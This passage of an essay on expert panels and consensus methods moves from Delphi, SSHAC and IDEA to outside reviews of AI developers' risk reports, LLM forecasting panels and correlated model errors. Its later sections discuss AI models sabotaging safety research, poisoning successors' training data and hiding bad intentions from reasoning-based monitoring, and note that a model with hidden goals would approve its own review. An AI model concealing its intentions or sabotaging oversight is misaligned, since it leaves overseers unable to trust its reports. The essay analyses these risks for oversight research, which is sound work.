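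Suppose five assessors estimate how often the trip function at the invented chemical plant fails. The numbers below are again powers of ten, so 2 means 1 failure in 100 demands. The true value is 2, because technicians leave the trip bypassed about 1% of the time. Assessor J knows this from the maintenance records, and assessor K has heard something similar from an operator.

| Assessor | First estimate | Second estimate, after seeing only the median | Second estimate, after reading J's reason |
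|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| K | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| L | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| M | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| N | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Range | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Distance of median from truth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first version, the organisers show the panel only the median, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The range halves, but the median is still 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too optimistic. J and K, who were closest to the truth, move away from it.

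More rounds would not help. If each assessor moves a share w of the way to the median m, an estimate x becomes

x + w(m − x).

The assessors stay in the same order, so the median does not change, while the range is multiplied by 1 − w in each round. If w is one half, three rounds reduce the range from 2 to 0.25. The highest and lowest failure probabilities then differ by a factor of only 1.8, but the median is still wrong by a factor of ten.

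In the second version, the organisers pass on J's reason. J and K keep their estimates, and the other three move halfway towards J's. The range again falls from 2 to 1, but the median is now about 1 in 320, so its error shrinks from a factor of ten to about three. Someone who saw only the range before and after could not tell whether the panel had converged through conformity, as in the first version, or through information, as in this one.

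A minority that refuses to revise its estimate can be wrong. If J had misread the records and the true figure was 1 in 10,000, the same revisions would have increased the median's error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 32. But the other assessors can check J's reason against the records, whereas a median doesn't include any reasons they could check.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that how much panelists changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and from the true answer. We would expect the second effect if people who know less are more willing to change their answers. It can improve a panel's answer even if nobody gives reasons.

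### Sackman's critique

Harold Sackman, also at RAND, attacked the method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He argued that a panel that sees its own median has in effect received the "correct" answer, because everyone knows that the organisers will report the median as the best estimate. Holdouts may also have to explain themselves and sit through another round of the same questions, which discourages disagreement. Sackman wanted to reserve "authentic consensus" for agreement that people reach by learning from each other and arguing about the issues.

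Sackman compared Delphi to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. A small, stationary point of light in a completely dark room appears to drift. Sherif asked people how far it moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three, where they could hear each other's answers. Each group's estimates soon converged. The light never moved, so agreeing didn't make anyone more accurate.

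The comparison is a little unfair to expert panels. Sherif's participants had only a dot of light in the dark to judge from, whereas assessors of a trip function have drawings, test results and maintenance records. The comparison applies best when experts have almost no evidence, which is also when organisers are most likely to want a Delphi.

Another of Sackman's examples shows that false information can produce as much agreement as true information. In the 1930s, Douglas McGregor asked people to predict how many members the Communist Party of the United States would have in 1936. Some people received the correct figures for earlier years, including 35,100 members in 1935. Others first answered without any figures and then received figures five times too high.

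| Figures provided | People | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Five times too high | The same 246 | 160,000 to 180,000 |

With no figures, the upper quartile was ten times the lower quartile. It was only about 15% higher than the lower quartile with correct figures, and about 13% higher with false ones. McGregor presented the false figures as membership figures, not as other people's opinions, so they were closer to false evidence than to the feedback in a second Delphi round, to which Sackman likened them. A safety panel can also receive false evidence, for instance if the developer's test report is wrong.

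Sackman also thought that many Delphi answers were careless. As a panellist in one study, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each, and then told the organiser that the answers deserved no confidence. Many of the questions were vague. If a panel is asked when "mass information utilities" will become common, one expert may be thinking of printed books and another of interactive computer services. Agreement on a date then doesn't show that the experts agree about anything, and no later event could prove them right or wrong. Some organisers later asked experts whether their forecasts had come true, but Sackman dismissed this as checking opinions against more opinions.

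Delphi's results were mixed when they could be checked against an independent criterion. A panel of seven forecasting the 1952 American presidential election converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. In a 1970 study by Farquhar, groups that met face to face estimated the staff needed for a software project much more accurately than Delphi groups did. A 1966 study by Campbell had favoured Delphi for forecasting 16 economic indicators. Sackman objected that Campbell's comparison groups had no leader and had to discuss each indicator for a fixed time, which may have made them perform unusually badly.

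Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked. His argument against treating convergence as evidence of accuracy is convincing. His case for abandoning the method is weaker, because he cited only a few studies whose questions had known answers, and concluded from the wider research that neither groups nor individuals did better in general, and neither did anonymous or open discussion.

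### How often Delphi improves estimates

Twenty-five years later, when more experiments had been done, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) compared Delphi with two simpler ways of using a group. One is to average the answers of people who never communicate, and the other is to let the members talk freely.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
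|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win at least 12 of the 14 decided comparisons only about 0.6% of the time. If it were no better than ordinary discussion, it would still win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time, so that result could easily be luck. Counting wins also doesn't show how large the improvements were, and researchers may have been less likely to publish failures.

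This partly answers Sackman, since it suggests that Delphi tends to do more than make people agree. However, Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured group methods. They also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original in important ways, such as how much the panellists know and what feedback they get. They thought a properly run Delphi might do better than the experiments suggested, which is possible, but the experiments they reviewed cannot confirm it.

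Later work fits the first comparison. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) found in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates. Prediction markets, and meetings that began with private estimates, improved little on that average. Yet participants preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, and considered the face-to-face groups highly effective. A panel's satisfaction with its process is therefore not a good guide to whether its answer is right.

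Communication may also reduce a bias that everyone shares, which averaging can't do. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), work groups forecast sales in four ways, including Delphi. All four were more accurate than averaging the members' biased individual forecasts. The members worked together and could presumably find out later how sales had turned out, whereas reviewers of rare accidents usually can't check their judgments against outcomes.

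### What changes people's minds

An average over many studies doesn't show why people change their answers. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, the psychologists who disputed the value of performance weights with Cooke, have both studied this question. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) studied people forecasting Australian rules football, where results are clear within days. Less confident forecasters were more likely to change their answers, which could help a panel if the more confident members know more. But later researchers cite the study as evidence that forecasts can converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate.

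In the most carefully controlled experiment, reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues asked 252 people recruited online ten yes/no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person gave an answer, a reason and a level of confidence, then saw between 6 and 18 other people's answers with reasons and could revise their own.

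The researchers showed each participant real answers from other people, but selected them so that two thirds were the opposite of the participant's own. The majority therefore carried no information about the truth, because it opposed participants who were right just as often as those who were wrong. Participants could improve only by judging the reasons.

People rarely changed their answers, and even in the group size with the most changes, they changed only slightly more than one in ten. About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and on one question changes for the worse clearly outnumbered the others. Neither the number of answers people saw nor the variety of the reasons had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

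People who started out wrong must have been more likely to change their answers than people who started out right, even though exchanging reasons barely changed overall accuracy. Most people were right initially on eight of the ten questions, and opinion was evenly split on the other two. Suppose 65% of the first answers were right. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, there would have been almost two changes for the worse for every change for the better. Instead, there were about as many of each. The reasons may have been more persuasive to people who were wrong, or these people may have held their views less firmly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, though people who reported less confidence were not more likely to change.

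The participants were not experts, and they could only answer yes or no, so they could not partly change their answers. Bolger and colleagues note that people in practical Delphi exercises usually change their answers much more. The design is useful mainly because good experiments need far fewer people. A real Delphi panel produces one group answer however many members it has, so comparing panels of five with panels of nine would take about 840 people. With prepared feedback, each participant counts separately, so 120 would be enough, plus a few dozen to supply the answers used as feedback. The number of people needed for real panels helps explain why Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *The Simulated Group Response Paradigm*, called the evidence for such methods scant, seventy years after Delphi's invention.

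### Running a panel so that it can learn

The most promising improvement is to have experts exchange reasons along with their numbers. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that detailed reasoning gives the best clue to the truth. An assessor can look for records to check a reason such as "the trip was bypassed on 1% of days", but can only decide how much to conform to a median of 1 in 1,000. Facts from outside the panel also help. In a RAND experiment, experts gave better answers when they received relevant facts with the questions.

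According to Sackman, Dalkey found that showing panellists only the median created as much consensus as showing them the median with arguments. If so, showing only the median is risky, because organisers who judge a panel by how closely it agrees would have no reason to collect the arguments, which take more work.

Experts may hold firm because they know something, as J did in the example, but also out of pride or because they haven't read the feedback. Most of the participants in the 2023 experiment held firm, including many who were wrong. It is better to ask holdouts for their reasons and check them than to give their answers more weight. Helmer's rule of asking only people with extreme answers for their reasons also seems a mistake. L is in the middle, so the panel would never find out if L chose 1 in 1,000 only because it was the figure in the safety case.

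Varied panels are attractive because they are more likely to include someone who has read the maintenance records, but experiments have not yet shown much benefit. In the 2023 study, the variety of reasons people saw made no clear difference to accuracy, though the study did not vary who was on the panel. Larger panels are not reliably better either. In a 1982 experiment by Boje and Murnighan with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, accuracy fell slightly and confidence rose as the groups grew, but there were at most seven groups of each kind.

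Stopping when the spread is small enough is probably the worst of the common rules, because a panel can meet it without learning anything, or even by losing members. Suppose J and K tire of the exercise and drop out after the first round. The range of the remaining estimates is 1, the same as after either revision in the table, but the median is now about 1 in 4,000, or forty times too optimistic. Organisers should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance, or stop when no new reasons appear, and publish the first estimates alongside the last.

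### Asking for the range of defensible views

Some procedures, including one from earthquake engineering, avoid much of the pressure to converge by not asking experts to agree on an answer. In the 1980s, two large studies of the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States gave very different average estimates of the earthquake hazard. Regulators and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how such studies should use experts. In its 1997 guidelines, the committee concluded that many of the main problems were with procedure, not seismology.

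The guidelines distinguish four things that experts might mean by consensus:

- They all believe in the same model or the same value.
- They all have the same probability distribution for an uncertain quantity.
- They all accept a combined distribution as a fair picture of the panel's views.
- They all accept a combined distribution as a fair picture of the views of the wider technical community.

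A conventional Delphi tends to aim for the first kind. SSHAC considered this unnecessary and often unrealistic, and aimed mainly for the last kind. For example, J and N disagree by a factor of 100 after their first estimates, but they could still both accept that competent assessors hold views from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and agree roughly how much weight each part of that range should get.

Experts in a SSHAC study take on different roles. Some argue for a particular model. Others are evaluators, who must consider all the models, including ones they would not choose, and justify the weight they give to each. Under later guidance, the goal is to capture the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. This makes it harder to drop a minority view, because leaving out a defensible interpretation counts as a mistake even if most experts reject it.

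There is little direct evidence that the hazard estimates from SSHAC studies are accurate, because the strong earthquakes they concern are too rare to check them against. The studies can also include only interpretations that somebody has proposed, so even a well-run one can miss a fault that the whole profession has overlooked.

### Discussing together and estimating alone

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers have been able to test, also leaves disagreement in place. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Experts first research a question and answer it on their own, giving their lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator, in person or online. Finally, each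 expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

The experts can question each other directly, unlike in a traditional Delphi. This helps uncover disagreements that exist only because they understood a word differently, as the ASSURANCE teams did with "catastrophic rupture". They lose some anonymity during the discussion, but nobody learns who gave which final answer, so an expert can agree with the chief engineer out of politeness and still write down a different number.

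Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered some of 155 questions about world events, most of which had a known answer within a year. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is

2(1 − p)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Someone who raises a forecast from 60% to 80% after a discussion improves from 0.32 to 0.08 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.72 to 1.28.

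Most people who changed their forecasts ended up with better average scores, and the forecasters' errors were no more correlated after the discussion than before it. At least in this tournament, people learned from each other without their mistakes becoming more alike.

The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so people may have improved just by thinking again. Those who posted more comments and shared more material had better scores, which supports the idea that discussion helps. But people keen enough to post a lot may also do more research and be better forecasters anyway.

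The forecasters also became more confident, giving narrower ranges after the discussion. Their level of activity had no clear relation to the width of their ranges, and Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges was enough to increase confidence. Across forecasters, confidence had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. So although the forecasts improved on average, the narrower ranges alone were not a sign of better forecasts.

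### Agreeing on a method before seeing the result

Both SSHAC and IDEA leave the organisers to decide how to combine several estimates, and that decision can matter as much as the estimates themselves. The median of the five assessors' first estimates is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average of their failure probabilities is 1 in 326, because J's and K's high figures dominate it. If the regulator requires 1 in 500 or better, the function passes with the median and fails with the average. Organisers who choose the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore decide whether the function passes. The organisers of the twelve-expert experiment on one safety function faced a similar choice about the three doubters.

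Cooke's notion of rational consensus is meant to prevent this. The experts and the people who commissioned the panel agree on a method for combining the estimates before they know what result it will give, and then accept the result as the panel's answer. In Cooke's own method, they agree on how each expert's performance on calibration questions will determine the weight of that expert's estimates. Nobody has to believe the result personally. J can go on thinking that the function fails on 1 in 100 demands and still accept that the panel followed the agreed procedure.

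Agreeing beforehand on a method for combining estimates removes most of the reason to put pressure on dissenters, since the panel can finish its work without changing their minds. It also makes the result easier to defend to someone who dislikes it. But agreement on a method is no more proof of quality than agreement on a number, so the method also needs a track record on questions with known answers. If the five assessors had all agreed beforehand to report the median of their first estimates, they would have reported 1 in 1,000, and J's maintenance records would not have changed the result.

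## Reviews of AI safety arguments by outside evaluators and language-model panels

Companies that build advanced AI models have started to publish arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and some let outsiders review those arguments. The arguments are looser than a nuclear safety case but also consist of claims, reasoning and evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several such reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

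### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with every reason

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It concludes that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding a weakness in the code they write. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses 16 of the report's claims.

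| Type of claim | Claims | Full agreement | Significant problem with the reasoning or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ways the model could cause harm | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| General claims about the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The reviewers fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Calculating kappa from these figures would make no sense, because a developer publishes only claims it accepts. The agreement expected by chance therefore equals the observed agreement, and kappa is zero however good the reviewer is.

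METR's reasons are more informative than the count of its agreements and disagreements. METR agreed that Opus 4 added little risk by sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models, even though Anthropic had not explained how it judged how hard this would be. They mainly disagreed about whether the model could hide bad intentions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. The reviewers replied that hiding a bad goal might not be complex. Training could have taught the model never to write such thoughts down, in which case Anthropic's tests might have found very little.

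They still considered this unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable. The second reason will stop applying as models become more capable. A developer and a reviewer who agree about one model could therefore disagree about its successor, even if neither has changed their mind about how well the tests work.

It's also unclear how closely the two sides agreed about the size of the risk. The reviewers called it "low" in their summary and "very low" later, without giving a probability. One reader might take this to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could believe they agreed with the review.

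METR had much more information than the public did. Its staff read the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's tests and a draft of the company's internal review. Seeing the draft probably helped them find problems, but it also means that the internal and external reviews were not independent.

The reviewers' most useful step may have been asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. Such penalties might teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If ten reviewers had accepted the first answer, they would have agreed with each other and could still have been wrong. As in the GPS jammer case,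 the reviewers learned more by checking an assurance than by accepting it.

Other assurances remained mostly unchecked. The reviewers could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models. They also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but spoke to only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five knowledgeable employees was aware of a problem, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time.

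An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the problems. Fixing problems is a good way to reach agreement because it improves the report. But anyone who saw only the final table would underestimate how much the two sides originally disagreed, so it helps that the review gives both sets of numbers.

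### A speed-up just below the threshold

In 2026 reviewers turned to whether AI was speeding up AI research. This matters for safety because people could have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour if models help build their successors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish it. They objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey because their own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

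The next disagreement centred on that possibility. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's policy as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from other factors, such as more computing power.

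In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below double, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double.

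In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

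The two sides nearly agreed on the number but described it differently. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. A reader who compared only the verdicts would see a dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed a line and miss how closely the estimates matched. That match isn't independent confirmation, because the reviewers calculated their estimate from the developer's data.

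For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team did its own analysis, and most members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The next table gives the estimates from benchmark scores that Brinsa and Lorica report in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

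| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 |

The range for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how hard the tasks are widens it considerably, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark exercises on industrial plants had the same problem, because a team's error range didn't account for the different models other teams might build. Here, a single team tried several sets of assumptions and published the spread.

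The reviewers did not rely only on benchmarks, and they did not all agree. They also wrote that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they had not expected substantial acceleration before they started. If so, their conclusion is a little more credible, because they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

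### What readers can check

The assessment took 11 weeks. Anthropic gave the reviewers benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with about 15 employees. It could decline individual requests, and the reviewers neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The reviewers controlled their methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers go faster.

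Much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might well have read it differently. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Outside readers can see that two parties with access to the same hidden evidence roughly agree about it, but they can't retrace the reasoning.

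Access can vary a lot even between reviews of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but did neither.

Such a veto weakens a favourable result when the company can commission reviews secretly. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones, so approval is 4.5 times as likely for a sound report. If the company announces the review in advance, the veto doesn't change this ratio, because people would notice if the review never appeared. But if the company could secretly commission three independent reviews and publish only a favourable one, it would have one to publish for 99.9% of sound reports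 and 49% of unsound ones. A published approval would then be only about twice as likely for a sound report.

Some of these judgements will be easier to check later than others. New models' benchmark scores will help show whether the faster trend lasted. Anthropic also gave the reviewers forecasts of a future model's results, which people with access can score once that model exists. The reviewers' estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without it. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa points out that this is different from how fast the models improve.

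Both sides agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but that conclusion is the hardest to check. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for it, just as a clean record is weak evidence that the trip function is reliable. The chance of such a year is 99.9% if the annual risk was 1 in 1,000 and 95% if it was 1 in 20.

The judgement about the threshold is easier to test, though not by asking more people. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the public evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing brought Anthropic's judgement closer to the reviewers', but it doesn't show who was right about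 the July models.

### When human raters agree or disagree

AI developers also use human experts to judge individual answers or safeguards. In a January 2026 study, three experts rated AI responses to mental health questions, and their agreement was low (pooled intraclass correlation 0.27). They disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses, and their disagreements reflected different clinical frameworks.

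If the disagreement were random, no expert's ratings could correlate with the truth at more than 0.52. Averaging the three experts' ratings would raise the reliability to 0.53 and the highest possible correlation to 0.73, so adding experts would seem useful. But experts who follow different frameworks don't vary randomly around a shared opinion. Suppose one rates a reply to a suicidal person by whether it immediately directs them to emergency help, and another by whether it keeps them talking. If they give it 5 and 1 out of 5, the average is 3, which represents neither view. More raters would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle what a good reply is.

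The low figure also doesn't show that all three experts were poor judges. If one framework predicts harm better than the others, the expert who uses it could be very accurate, like the fifth rater, who was accurate but would have been excluded for disagreeing with the others. To find out, researchers would need to follow what happened to people, or at least agree on what the rating should measure. A system trained on the average rating would learn a compromise between the frameworks, and that compromise would be least meaningful for the most dangerous cases.

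In an October 2026 paper, two assessors scored 30 security controls with kappas between 0.58 and 0.73, and the researchers drew the opposite inference, taking this agreement as reassurance. The kappas are respectable, but 30 controls is a small sample. If the only possible scores were pass and fail, and each assessor gave each score half the time, a kappa of 0.58 would mean that they disagreed on about six controls, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.87.

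A precise kappa of 0.73 would suggest that a second assessor applying the same scoring rules would usually reach the same answer. It would be good evidence that the scores were accurate only if the assessors did not tend to make the same mistakes. If they relied on the same documents, for example, both could give the same score to a control that existed only on paper. Trying to break through some of the controls would be a better test of whether the scores were right.

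### Fifty copies of one model

Replacing human experts with language models makes agreement much easier to obtain. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) proposed using a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to put probabilities on individual claims in a safety case. The case was for an AI system that someone might misuse for cyberattacks. One claim was that the developer would take the system offline within a day of the overall safety claim becoming false. Assessing that claim requires estimating how likely executives are to follow an expensive emergency procedure.

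The panel had 50 simulated experts, all of them instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist, technology futurist or regulatory policy analyst, so ten roles appeared twice. The procedure was as follows:

1. Each instance received a description of the scenario and estimated a probability between 0% and 100%.
2. The program calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points, it stopped.
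3. Otherwise, it sent every instance a summary of the group's results and the individual answers, and asked again, for up to five rounds.
4. It combined the answers, giving each instance a weight inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that instance's answers across the rounds.

Barrett and colleagues reasonably complain that outsiders find it hard to trust a probability that a developer's staff chose subjectively and that nobody else can reproduce. A published script solves part of this problem, since a regulator can run it again and get a similar answer. But Barrett and colleagues also treat stability as a sign of quality. They say that their weighting emphasises "stable and credible contributions" and makes the forecast more reliable.

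The weighting favors expert instances that don't change their answers. Suppose one instance answers 60%, 62% and 61% in three rounds, while another starts at 60%, reads a good argument and moves to 30% and then 20%. Their standard deviations are about 0.8 and 17, so the first gets about 21 times the weight of the second, even if the argument was right and the second instance understood it. An instance that gave the same answer every time would have a standard deviation of zero and, unless the program sets a limit, infinite weight.

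The spread between the simulated experts also depends partly on the chosen temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Barrett and colleagues chose a high value, 1.5, to get diverse views. They found that a temperature of 2 gave useless answers, 0 gave answers that were too similar, and values between 1 and 1.75 gave broadly similar results. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on the setting within that range, but not that the model's opinion is correct. Organisers can also make simulated experts agree more by lowering the temperature, whereas they have to find out how much human experts agree.

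All 50 instances also have the same training. A role may lead an instance to emphasise economics or regulation, but it can't supply knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks. If the instances' errors were correlated at 0.8, the panel would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts.

### Testing the simulated panel on known answers

Barrett and colleagues tested the method against the already known answers to 100 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Metaculus had posted all the questions after 1 December 2023, and the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, so it could not have remembered the answers. Few of the studies of human safety reviewers had a check this good.

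The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters on Metaculus, and Barrett and colleagues report that this gave it a better calibration score. They add that the humans had an advantage in the comparison because their final forecasts could use additional news, sometimes six months' worth or more.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful, however, because a panel that avoids extreme answers can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of all the events happen. A forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who answers 90% or 10% and is right nine times out of ten. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.50 and 0.18.

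The researchers also found that the panel was more likely to be wrong on questions where its instances disagreed more, although the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual cut-off. This is some evidence that agreement predicted accuracy, but part of the relationship may come from questions where the panel's answer was near 50%. Such forecasts are wrong about half the time even if they are perfectly calibrated, and answers have more room to spread out there than near 0% or 100%. To show that agreement gave information beyond the average forecast, the researchers would have to compare questions with similar average forecasts but different amounts of spread.

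The test is weaker evidence of how well models judge the claims in a safety case. People can look up the answers to Metaculus questions within months or years, but they may never find out whether executives would shut down a dangerous and profitable system. A model that forecasts public events well may have learned patterns from news coverage that don't apply to a private company's emergency procedures.

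Safety cases also need much more extreme probabilities. Barrett and colleagues calculated the confidence needed in a small piece of the cyber misuse case. That piece has seven parts that must all hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole piece requires 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. To show with 95% confidence that claims the panel rates at 99.3% are true that often, researchers would need about 430 such claims without a single failure. A hundred forecasting questions are far too few, and most of them presumably have far less extreme answers. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence where the evidence consists of judgements about the future. They present the method as worth further investigation and recommend that people from outside the company also search the safety case for flaws.

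### Language models as reviewers of assurance cases

Language models can look for problems in a safety argument instead of estimating probabilities. This could help reviewers with long safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may end up checking mainly how the case is presented.

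Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases, the wider category that includes safety cases, into formal rules. The rules describe each criterion, the problems that can arise and possible fixes. The researchers included these rules in their instructions to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, all written in a notation that represents the argument as a tree of claims and evidence.

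The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models did fairly well. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments that were too general to help the developers. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews.

None of the three measures counts the real flaws that a model found and missed. A reviewer could write a clear and useful comment about an ambiguous claim and still not notice that the safety case omits the hazard that makes the system dangerous. Where human judgement is the standard, a high score shows only that a person liked the review. The program that learned to reproduce two reviewers' shared scores for defeaters had the same limitation.

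Agreement between models is probably most informative on the formal parts of a review, such as whether a claim in the diagram has any evidence attached. That question has a definite answer, which a person can check in seconds. Judging whether the evidence is good enough requires knowledge of the system, which the document may not contain. If four models all call an argument complete, they may all have missed the same omission.

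### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make many of the same errors, though using several still seems better than using copies of one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed.

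The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The chance that an answer they agree on is wrong also depends on how often both are wrong, which the figure doesn't measure. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently, only about 0.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they instead both err on 6% of the questions, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. The problem is worse for accept/reject verdicts because there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

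Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy. They found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, and that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Both findings complicate the choice of a panel. A panel made up of the most accurate model from each of several companies may have unusually similar blind spots. If a developer uses a model to help write a safety case, a similar model may review it too generously. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. This could be a good way to find mistakes, since Claude may notice an inconsistency that people missed. But Claude's approval would add little reassurance that it has no hidden bad intentions, because a model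 that had them would have a reason to approve.

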